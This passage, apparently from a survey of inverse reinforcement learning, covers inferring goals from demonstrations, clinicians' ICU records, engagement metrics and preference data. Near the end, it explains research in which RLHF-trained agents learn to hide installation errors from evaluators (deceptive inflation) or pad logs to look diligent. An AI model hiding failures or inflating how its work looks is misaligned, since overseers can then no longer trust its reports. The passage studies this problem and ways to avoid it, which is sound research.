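Selection also distorts what a learner infers about the demonstrator's goals. For a one-off decision, softmax IRL infers values from the log odds of the choices. Keeping only the episodes that ended well multiplies the odds by the ratio of the actions' chances of being kept, so

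inferred advantage of a over b = true advantage + ln [P(kept | a) / P(kept | b)]

Suppose that traders make 900 cautious trades and 100 risky ones, and their firm saves only the most profitable as examples. A risky trade has a 30% chance of qualifying and a cautious one 2%, which leaves 30 risky trades and 18 cautious ones. The full record implies that the traders value a risky trade 2.2 less than a cautious one, but the saved examples imply that they value it 0.5 more, so the traders seem to seek risk when they usually avoided it.

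The direction of the error depends on the threshold. If the firm saved every trade that avoided a loss, and 95% of cautious trades and 60% of risky ones avoided a loss, the traders would look slightly more cautious than they are. Demonstrations exaggerate the taste for risk when safe choices seldom meet the threshold for being saved.

An analyst who knows how many trades of each kind the firm discarded can subtract the logarithm in the formula and recover the original estimate. Without those counts, more successful examples won't help. The analyst also needs the failures to estimate how risky each trade was, because every risky trade in the saved examples made money.

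## Inferring treatment objectives from clinicians' records

Hospitals usually record their failures, unlike the firm in the previous example. MIMIC, a public database from a Boston hospital, covers tens of thousands of intensive care stays, including those in which the patient died. It contains vital signs, lab results and treatments, but seldom the reasons for a treatment. CAIL-T, described earlier, used MIMIC-III to look for a policy. Several other studies have tried to infer the clinicians' objectives from these records.

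### What the charts leave out

Researchers usually extract a table of measurements and treatments from the records, which omits much of what the staff knew. A learner can mistake the effects of this missing information for the doctors' preferences. Suppose two patients have the same blood pressure, and a doctor gives a drug to raise it only to the one whose skin is cold and gray. A learner that sees only the table will conclude that the doctor is nearly indifferent to treatment at that pressure. If some patients have refused a breathing tube, doctors will seem to care less about low oxygen than they do. If a ward takes patients off ventilators only when enough staff are there to watch them, doctors will seem to mind long ventilation less at night. Staffing is also a confounder, because patients on a short-staffed ward may do worse whatever the treatment.

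Filling in missing measurements can create further errors. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) carried each patient's last measurement forward and used typical healthy values before the first measurement. As a result, a doctor who treats an obviously ill patient before the lab results come back seems to be treating a healthy one.

### Earlier studies of ventilation and blood pressure

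Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied when clinicians take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give. They used 707 admissions from MIMIC-III in which adults spent at least a day on a ventilator and received the sedative propofol. They excluded patients who died in the hospital. This causes the selection problem described in the previous section, because the data omit cases in which a clinician removed the ventilator too early and the patient died.

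The reward had seven parts, based on guidance from clinicians at another hospital, and the learner had to infer the weight of each part. The researchers' first method failed to converge. They blamed this partly on bed shortages and clinicians' personal preferences, which affect how long patients stay and how often they go on and off the ventilator. They switched to a Bayesian method, which uses the softmax rule to score how well each set of weights explains the clinicians' choices.

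| Part of the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Vital signs within the normal range | 0.26 |
| No sudden changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Keeping the patient off it | 0.12 |
| Not leaving the patient off it when oxygen measures are poor | 0.08 |
| Time on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Not putting the patient back on it | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that clinicians care most about keeping vital signs stable and limiting time on the ventilator. But the evidence for the weights behind this conclusion is weak. On 141 admissions set aside for testing, the policy based on them matched 53.9% of the clinicians' decisions, while a policy that weighted all seven parts of the reward equally matched 53.5%. Policies based on three random sets of weights matched only 14% to 24%, which is evidence against those alternatives. The sign of the largest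 weight is also unclear, because the printed formula adds time on the ventilator to the reward, although it is described as a cost in the text.

For the ventilator alone, the policy matched 99.7% of decisions, but a rule that always kept a patient's ventilation as it was at the previous step would probably do about as well. The test admissions average more than 1,000 ten-minute steps each, and clinicians rarely change ventilation from one step to the next.

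Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, studied how clinicians treat low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). Their data covered 16,502 adults from MIMIC-III in half-hour steps. Doctors had told the researchers that they think of values as "acceptable" or "concerning", so the researchers divided five measurements into low, medium and high ranges and learned a reward for each of the 243 combinations. Only about 73 had a reward clearly different from zero.

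The inferred reward favored higher blood pressure, more urine and a stable heart rate. A practicing intensive-care doctor confirmed that these treatments are meant to raise blood pressure and urine output. He was surprised that the boundary for low blood pressure was only 47, but suggested that doctors might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. He disagreed with some of the intermediate rewards, which at times gave more weight to creatinine, a measure of kidney function, than to blood pressure. These intermediate rewards also varied between runs of the algorithm.

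His review is evidence that the extremes make sense, but most doctors could have said in advance that very low pressure is bad. Tradeoffs between moderately bad conditions are harder to state, and the results were least reliable for those. The reward also left out behavior that was predictable from the chart. A clone matched 73.7% of decisions in the test data, while the policy based on this reward matched 64.4%. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that clinicians use facts outside the data and that the records mix many people's decisions.

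### The smallest change that makes clinicians look right

Neither study estimated how much the missing facts mattered. Benac and colleagues try to estimate this by calculating how much the reward would have to change for each patient to make the clinicians' choices look optimal. They call the method minimum-perturbation IRL.

For episode n, such as one patient's stay, let x_nt be the recorded state at step t and a_nt the recorded action. The perturbation z_n changes the reward for that episode only. The problem is to choose a shared reward and a set of perturbations that

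minimize Σ_n ‖z_n‖

subject to Σ_n,t d(a_nt, π(x_nt, z_n)) ≤ ζ

Here π is the optimal policy under the changed reward, d measures how badly it fits the recorded action, and ζ is the total misfit the analyst will accept. If every z_n is zero, this is conventional IRL, which usually can't reduce the misfit below a certain level. At the other extreme, z_n could encode every action in the stay and remove the misfit completely.

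The size of z_n is meaningful only if the learner can't rescale it. If the reward contained a product φz, doubling φ would allow the learner to halve z without changing the policy. Benac and colleagues therefore fix the way the perturbation enters the reward:

r(x, a, z_n) = r̄(x, a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) z_n,k,a

κ(x, μ_k) = exp(−‖x − μ_k‖² / 2σ²)

The base reward r̄ is the same for all episodes. Each kernel κ equals 1 at its center μ_k and fades with distance, so the coefficient z_n,k,a raises or lowers the reward for action a only in states near that center. In the blood-pressure example, the reward for treatment A would be higher for patients with low blood pressure. The size of z_n is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. It counts once per episode because a single hidden fact about a patient can affect many decisions.

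In practice, the algorithm replaces the limit ζ with penalties and works in two phases:

1. Set all perturbations to zero and fit the base reward and the action values Q. The loss is low when the recorded actions are probable and when Q is consistent with the reward and the value of the next state. The consistency term keeps the model from simply cloning the actions.
2. Freeze the base reward, then fit the perturbations and kernel centers while continuing to adjust Q.

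The loss in the second phase is

−Σ log π(a_nt | x_nt, z_n) + λ₁ × (inconsistency of Q) + λ₂ Σ_n (Σ_k ‖z_n,k‖₂ + ‖z_n‖₁) + λ₃ × (drift of Q)

The λ₂ term penalizes large perturbations and tends to switch off whole unneeded kernels. The λ₃ term penalizes changes in the unperturbed Q. Without this penalty, Q could explain the remaining behavior by itself, and less information would seem to be missing.

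Benac and colleagues tested the method on the navigation tasks, cancer simulator and intensive-care records described earlier. The records cover hourly decisions in 1,684 stays from MIMIC-IV. The table compares the method's results with those of conventional IRL, and its navigation figures cover only the regions where the agent turns.

| Task and recorded information | Matched by conventional IRL | Matched with perturbations | Average perturbation size |
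|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation: two turns, one hidden fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation: two turns, two hidden facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer: all but the weakest variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
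| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, the perturbation size follows the number of hidden facts, not the number of turns. In plots of the perturbations, the episodes formed two groups when there was one hidden fact and four when there were two. The method can also find where information is missing. When the cancer simulator's records included only the time, the largest perturbations were near months 3, 9 and 22, where conventional IRL made most of its errors.

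In intensive care, adding weak predictors to time hardly changed the perturbation size, while adding all the recorded variables reduced it from 13.7 to 5.6. This is reasonable evidence that the size reflects how much the missing variables would help explain the decisions. However, the size measures reward rather than information, and it depends on settings such as the softmax temperature, which the researchers held at 0.3. A size of 5.6 therefore can't by itself show whether a chart is nearly complete.

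### Missing facts, habits or mistakes

The rise from 63.2% to 89.4% is easy to overinterpret. With 30 kernels and four actions, each stay has 120 adjustable coefficients but averages only about 60 hourly decisions. The penalties keep most coefficients small, but each stay's perturbation is still fitted to the same decisions used to score the model. With perturbations, the model matches about 90% of decisions even when time is the only recorded variable. Benac and colleagues used one set of demonstrations per task and don't report a test on new patients.

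The method also assumes that the clinicians were nearly optimal, so it treats every deviation from the shared reward as a sign of missing information. A doctor who gave fluids out of habit, because of a misjudgment, or because the patient wanted them would produce the same perturbation as one who noticed that the patient was dehydrated. In the simulations, hidden facts explained the choices because the researchers had put them there. They did not test the method on demonstrators who made mistakes.

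Bovenzi and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the perturbation method, make the opposite assumption about similar data, treating deviation from other clinicians' usual practice as a sign of poor treatment. They fit a reward to data from 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, remove the half of the stays that deviate most from the policy it implies, and fit the reward again. But patients in the removed stays were not significantly more or less likely to die in the hospital (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). If the clinicians had made serious mistakes in those stays, we would expect more deaths. However, deaths in the hospital are a crude measure, and the removed patients may have differed in other ways.

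Bovenzi and colleagues also find that Black patients with low blood pressure would gain more than White patients from the usual treatment. They measure this gain with the reward they inferred, not with improvements in health. Unequal treatment could produce this result, but so could unrecorded differences between the patients.

### Doctors who miss heart attacks

To separate these explanations, researchers need data on outcomes and some variation in treatment that is unrelated to the patients' condition. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, had both in their study of 246,265 visits to a large hospital's emergency department. Doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients then received a stent or heart surgery.

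The researchers trained an algorithm on 16,405 recorded variables to predict which tests would lead to treatment. They used it only to pick out groups of patients, then checked what happened to those patients, instead of assuming that doctors were wrong whenever they disagreed with the algorithm.

Many tests had little chance of helping. In the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained, compared with a common limit of $150,000. As with the New York judges' misrankings, private knowledge can't justify these choices, because the tests rarely found anything even in the patients the doctors had picked. But doctors who judge the risk correctly may still order too many tests because hospitals earn money from them.

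Financial incentives to test can't explain why doctors left high-risk patients untested. Only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group got a test. Nobody knows what tests on the others would have found (the selective-labels problem), and doctors knew things that the algorithm didn't. Its predictions implied 2,738 positive tests among untested high-risk patients, about ten times as many as doctors had found in the same data. Adding electrocardiograms, which doctors see but research datasets usually omit, lowered the predicted risk for all of the highest-risk untested patients who had one.

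Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines call for considering a test when the risk of a serious heart problem or death is above 2%. In the highest-risk group, 0.15% of untested patients, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died. Their doctors may have recognized the danger but thought them too frail to treat. But doctors who suspect a heart problem order at least an ECG, even for frail patients, and among high-risk patients who got neither a test nor an ECG, the rate was still 4.3%.

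The strongest evidence comes from differences between shifts. Patients seen by some triage teams got more tests than those seen by others, and arrival time determined which team a patient saw. Among the highest-risk fifth of patients, estimated one-year mortality was 2.6 percentage points (about a third) lower on the shifts that tested most than on those that tested least. Across all patients, more testing made no detectable difference to mortality. The comparison assumes that shifts differed only in testing, and patients' recorded characteristics were similar across shifts.

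Doctors' errors seem to come partly from using too simple a model of risk. A model with 49 variables best predicted whom doctors tested, while one with 224 best predicted the test results. Doctors also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. Someone applying conventional IRL to these decisions could conclude that doctors care more about finding blockages in patients with chest pain, when they are overestimating those patients' risk.

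### Radiologists who differ in skill

Doctors who see similar patients can also make different choices because some are better at reading the evidence. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) studied radiologists who diagnose pneumonia. As Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains, radiologists who diagnosed more patients with pneumonia also missed more cases. If they were equally skilled and differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more should have missed fewer.

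An invented example shows how to separate the two. Two radiologists each see 100 randomly assigned patients, of whom 10 have pneumonia. Let b be the benefit of diagnosing a sick patient and c the cost of diagnosing a healthy one. The entries in the last column come from the inequalities in the section on bounding the reward.

| | Diagnosed: sick, healthy | Not diagnosed: sick, healthy | Possible c/b |
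|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 9, 3 | 1, 87 | 0.01 to 3 |
| Second radiologist | 7, 13 | 3, 77 | 0.04 to 0.54 |

The second radiologist diagnoses 20 patients to the first's 12 and still misses three times as many cases, so he or she must be less skilled. But both could have the same values, with the same c/b anywhere from 0.04 to 0.54. A learner that assumed equal skill would attribute the difference in diagnoses to different attitudes toward missing a case. Comparing their skill this way requires patients to be randomly assigned, because a radiologist who saw sicker patients could diagnose more and miss more without being less skilled.

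Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. Their model suggests that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so less skilled ones sensibly diagnose more patients to compensate. Improving radiologists' skills would therefore work better than making them all follow the same guideline. The radiologists in this model know how unreliable their readings are, whereas Mullainathan and Obermeyer's doctors are unaware of their errors and so don't compensate for them.

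### A procedure for analysts

An analyst should start by asking clinicians which facts they use that the chart omits. For each fact, the analyst should note which decisions it affects and which preference it could be mistaken for. Staff rosters, records of patients' wishes and nurses' notes may exist elsewhere in the hospital, and adding them to the data is better than modeling their absence.

The next step is to refit the reward with different recorded variables removed, as analysts do when choosing Γ. If the inferred weights change greatly without urine output, for example, an unrecorded fact of similar importance could change them just as much. The perturbation method can show where in the treatment the model lacks information. To guard against overfitting, the analyst could fit each patient's perturbation to the first half of the stay and check whether it improves predictions for the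 second half. A perturbation that reflects a doctor's habit could also pass this check, so the analyst still has to compare clinicians.

This comparison should use situations where clinicians' opinions differ. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find situations in which clinicians make very different choices about low blood pressure. If the duty roster determines who treats whom, the analyst can then compare how often each doctor gives a treatment in those situations, as in the blood-pressure example. Large differences between doctors point to habit, skill or differing aims. If the rates are similar, unrecorded facts or chance could explain the varied choices, and patient outcomes may help to decide between these explanations.

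Clinicians can also review the decisions that the model explains worst. It is better to ask them what they would want to know in each case before showing them the inferred reward, because they may agree with it just because it seems plausible. An experiment can test their answers. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied the information shown to professional radiologists and found that contextual information improved their performance, while AI predictions, on average, did not.

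Finally, the analyst should report all the rewards that remain plausible. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, look for a set of rewards whose policies stay fairly close to past practice and allow reliable evaluation. In the ventilator study, the reported set would have to include both the inferred weights and the equal ones, since they matched the clinicians almost equally well. The weight on not putting a patient back on the ventilator could then be 0.02 or 0.14.

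## Learning human values from observed behavior

The clinicians in the previous section were trying to help their patients, so researchers could start from a short list of plausible goals. No such list exists for people in general. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to learn human values from what people do. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans call this approach promising overall, partly because records of behavior are plentiful. But they warn that a learner with a wrong model of what people know will draw wrong conclusions about what they value.

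### The closed café

Most demonstrators in earlier sections knew more than the learner assumed. Steinhardt and Evans describe one who knows less, a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed concludes that they wanted something other than a drink, such as a walk.

Suppose this person values a coffee at 5 and the walk at −1, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the café is open. Going has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3, so under the softmax rule the person goes 95% of the time. A learner that assumes the person knows the café is closed can't explain these trips by the coffee, so it infers that the walk itself is worth 3. An assistant with this inferred reward would have no reason to tell the person that the café is closed. If the person found out, they would go only 27% of the time, but the learner would still predict 95%.

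A learner can also misjudge what people want if it is wrong about what they know or believe. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. If the learner doesn't account for forgetting, someone who keeps forgetting passwords may seem to want to reset them.

### An argument against learning values from behavior

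A stronger objection than Steinhardt and Evans's own would run as follows:

1. People's values show only through their choices.
2. Those choices also depend on information and beliefs that nobody recorded.
3. A model can predict the choices accurately while dividing them wrongly between values and beliefs.

If all this is true, a machine could predict everything people do and still be wrong about what they want.

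People show their values through their choices, but also when they explain themselves, answer questions and regret what they did. The person outside the closed café, for example, would probably just say that they wanted coffee. A learner still has to interpret this behavior, but it will make different errors than it does when interpreting choices.

Choices nearly always depend on unrecorded information, but this matters more in some cases than others. Steinhardt and Evans accept that when people pick their favorite photos from a display, a learner can treat them as fully informed. Navigation is another fairly favorable case. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps inferred people's route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%, in what they believe is the largest published real-world use of IRL. An app that suggests routes may not need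 to determine whether drivers avoid a street because they dislike it or because they know about its potholes, as long as the potholes remain.

The claim about prediction matters most, and it holds as long as circumstances stay the same. In the café example, a coffee worth 5 and an 80% chance of finding the café open lead to the same behavior as a coffee worth 10 and a 40% chance. Favoring simple explanations doesn't resolve this ambiguity in general. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner can't recover both a reward and a model of behavior from one dataset by looking for the simplest combination of the two.

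The right explanation of someone's behavior can predict it slightly worse than a wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, which may be better than a learner that knows about the goal but has some details wrong.

More observations can also make a learner more confident in the wrong answer. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a standard softmax learner was very confident that she cared less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she did finish, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed all her choices to noise. A learner that allowed that Alice might give extra weight to the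 present never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

Changing the circumstances can separate the explanations. If a reliable source told the first café visitor that the café had a 50% chance of being open, that visitor would go 82% of the time, while the one who values coffee at 10 would go 98% of the time. The person with the boring task would take a shortcut to the goal if one appeared, but a learner that thinks this person enjoys the task would predict that they'd carry on. So a learner that has to predict behavior under new information needs to separate beliefs from values.

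But experiments don't settle every case. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior well in many circumstances, yet most people wouldn't want an assistant to keep offering him cigarettes. They would be relying on what they know about addiction and on a judgment about which of Bob's conflicting wishes should count, and his behavior alone doesn't provide that judgment.

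### How wrong can the model be?

Every model of human choice is somewhat wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the standard models are well known to have this problem and examines how much of the error researchers have to remove.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a person could behave almost exactly as the learner assumes and still lead it to infer a very wrong reward. This holds in any problem with continuous actions and for any set of demonstrations, and the squared error can exceed half the largest possible value.

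In one example, people set a dial between 0 and 1 and tend to choose settings that suit their taste θ, which has the same range. Suppose people with a θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than expected to choose a setting within a tiny window around 0.9. If the window is a trillionth wide, this changes their overall behavior by less than 0.1%. But if the only recorded choice falls in that window, a learner should infer that θ is almost 0, while a softmax learner infers that it is close to 1.

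Hong and colleagues consider such quirks unlikely, because they have to coincide with the recorded actions. They also prove a milder result. If the probability of each action depends on the reward parameters in a well-behaved way (strong log-concavity, with constant c), then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (average error in the human model)

The model error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the assumed ones. Roughly, the condition means that once increasing a parameter makes an action less attractive, increasing it further can't make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

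Experiments with grid mazes and a spacecraft-landing game tested how the accuracy of the inferred reward depends on the assumed model of the demonstrator. The simulated demonstrators had false beliefs about the controls, overvalued the near future, or were still learning. Ten human players also tried the game and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. In all these tests, the inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to the demonstrator's real behavior.

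This is encouraging for narrow tasks, but the learner had to infer only one number each time, such as the location of the landing pad. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrations identify a unique reward, and its bound guarantees little when the model error is large. In the café example, a learner that assumes full knowledge would assign a 27% probability to something the person does 95% of the time, even if it knew the true reward.

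Skalse and Abate drop the assumption of a unique reward and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies, with 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones. They prove that if the learner is at all wrong about the demonstrator's discount factor or about how actions affect the next state, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the reward it infers and the demonstrator's true reward.

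The shaping terms from the first section show why. Adding Φ(s) − 0.96 E[Φ(s′)] to a reward doesn't change the behavior of someone whose discount factor is 0.96, so a learner that assumes this value can't rule out such a term. If the true factor is 0.95, the term equals one that doesn't affect behavior, Φ(s) − 0.95 E[Φ(s′)], plus an extra −0.01 E[Φ(s′)]. Φ can be as large as we like, and a value of 1,000 in some state would leave a penalty of 10 for going there, even though the person doesn't mind it.

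Some errors in the model of behavior do no harm. A wrong softmax temperature, for example, only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But no continuous model of behavior, including the softmax rule, can guarantee a small error in the reward when the observed behavior is slightly off. Someone who chooses tea 50.025% of the time has the opposite preference from someone who chooses it 49.975% of the time, and it would take millions of choices to tell them apart.

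The two papers are compatible. Small errors in the human model may do little damage when there are only a few, clearly different candidate rewards, but there is no such assurance when almost any reward is possible. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the candidates might avoid some of their worst cases, as long as the true reward is still a candidate. This is easy to ensure for a landing pad and very hard for human values, so I agree with the pessimists about what a guarantee can cover.

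### Engagement as evidence of what people want

Social media companies already infer what users want from their behavior. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these companies to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. The deliberate side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and it wants to continue after each item with probability q. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, which happens with probability p, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. The averages per visit are

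items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away. The table uses invented values of v = 2.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 7.5 |
| More worthwhile (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 15 |
| More compulsive (q = 0.8, p = 0.83) | 10 | 2.5 |
| Even more compulsive (q = 0.8, p = 0.88) | 12.3 | 0.2 |
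| Too compulsive (q = 0.8, p = 0.9) | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes double the length of a visit, but one doubles the benefit and the other cuts it by two thirds. A company that measures only the length of visits couldn't tell them apart with a randomized test, which would show correctly that each change caused people to stay longer, but not whether they were glad they did. If the company keeps making the feed more compulsive, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the longest visits occur exactly where the benefit reaches zero.

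Companies could also look at other behavior, such as whether a user visits at all. In the model, the deliberate side makes that decision, so a visit shows that the user expects some benefit, though not how much.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023, for each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the tweets without knowing which list each came from.

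Users liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly better overall than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that the algorithm chose expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and its choices overall made users feel worse about their political opponents (0.17 standard deviations). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

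So engagement was a weak guide to stated preferences overall and a misleading one for politics. However, the preference gaps are small, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also covers a single moment, so it doesn't show lasting effects on attitudes.

### Asking people and reading their reasons

The alternative is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each user rated highest from the roughly twenty collected. The resulting lists contained less anger and less hostility between political groups. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. With only twenty tweets to choose from, the simulation may have missed civil posts by opponents that users would have welcomed.

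Survey answers are also scarce compared with clicks, and people can be wrong about themselves. Bob, for example, might say he wants to smoke. Steinhardt and Evans discuss giving more weight to choices people make after thinking hard, consulting experts or trying the options. This fits the common view that careful decisions reflect a person's values better than hasty ones, but they note that nobody has turned this idea into a practical and safe algorithm.

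Text contains far more explanations. A message that reads "went for coffee, but they'd closed" resolves the café case. In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans considered it hard even to work out from books or videos what people were doing. Language models have made this far easier for text. But people leave out what their readers already know, and they give reasons that make them look good. A model that learns from their explanations may learn which reasons people find acceptable instead of the reasons they acted on.

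### Letting people teach the machine

Another reply is to treat the person and the machine as working together, rather than having the person act while the machine watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot treats each human action as evidence about the reward, and the human has a reason to choose informative actions.

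In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies in any combination of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that starts with no idea of θ and assumes the person is doing what is best for themselves would conclude that θ is above 0.5, probably well above, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.04, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

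A less efficient demonstration is sometimes better to learn from than the most efficient one, but the benefit depends on the person and the robot interpreting the actions in the same way.

Cooperative IRL also doesn't solve the problem of missing facts in general. In its standard form, the human and the robot see the same state of the world, and only the reward is hidden from the robot. A fixed fact that affects only the reward can be treated as part of what is hidden, so if an owner steers their robot around a vase, the robot could infer that the vase is valuable. A tail light isn't a fixed fact of this kind, and in the café case the person is the one who lacks information. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relax the assumption that the human is rational, but they rely on the human being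 fully informed. Their algorithm is exponentially faster because of that reliance, so dropping it would lose the speedup.

### When the evaluator sees less than the AI

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge what an AI system did, and they often see only part of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when training ignores this. If s is what really happened and o is what the evaluator saw, the system learns to maximize

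G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

Here G is the true return and B(s′ | o) is the probability the evaluator assigns to s′ after seeing o. The system is rewarded for how good its work looks to the evaluator.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 4, skipping the installation 0, a failure with a visible error −2, and a hidden failure −3 because it is harder to fix. A hidden failure and a skipped installation both leave the log blank, and the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a blank log conceals a failure.

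| What the agent does | True average | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Training would teach the agent to hide errors unless the evaluator thought a blank log had at least a two-thirds chance of concealing a failure. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors in this way deceptive inflation. An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem, which they call overjustification. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, the agent may produce long, unwanted logs to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given situation always produces the same observation for the evaluator, and training favors a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the suboptimal policy must show at least one of these two faults.

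Training can take the evaluator's limited view into account. In four small tests with simulated evaluators, ordinary training never found the best policy, while a version given a model of what the evaluators saw and believed found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Even a perfect model of the evaluator can leave the goal ambiguous. For example, if a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, the feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases, and a reward that strongly favors suppression would fit that feedback equally well.

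Where no such ambiguity exists, they prove that small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But developers would still have to find out what evaluators believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes crediting feedback to what evaluators think the AI did instead of what it did. It cites an experiment in which people watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Under this proposal, their approval would count in favor of grasping. The work is theoretical, and applying it would require a good model of when people misread what they see.

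### Hidden causes in preference data

The people who compare an AI's answers often wrote the questions too, which creates confounding. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a user's aims affect both what they ask and which answer they prefer. For example, if most people who ask about drug doses are worried parents who like cautious answers, a reward model may learn that caution is best for all such questions. A nurse who needs an exact figure would then get a warning instead.

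The researchers study this with a public dataset of conversations, some about being helpful and some about avoiding harm. They vary how closely the prompt type matches the user's aim, down to fully random assignment, which removes the confounding. They also train a reward model whose structure follows the problem's causal diagram.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists emotions, social norms and cultural context among the hidden factors in preference data. It develops bounds for confounded logs but leaves applying them to human feedback for future work. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests using an instrumental variable to separate an answer's quality from surface features such as length and a confident tone, but a suitable variable may be hard to find.

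So far, the measured gains from causal methods are modest. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that language models trained with its causal reward model gave final answers that were 1.5% more accurate on familiar kinds of tests and 1.1% more accurate on unfamiliar ones. The reward model was also harder to exploit, meaning that high predicted rewards coincided with real improvements for longer.

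Developers can avoid some confounding by assigning questions to raters at random, so that a rater's aims no longer determine which questions they judge. But a rater who didn't ask the question may not know why someone else did. For example, a worried parent and a nurse may type the same words, and the rater can't tell which of them asked.
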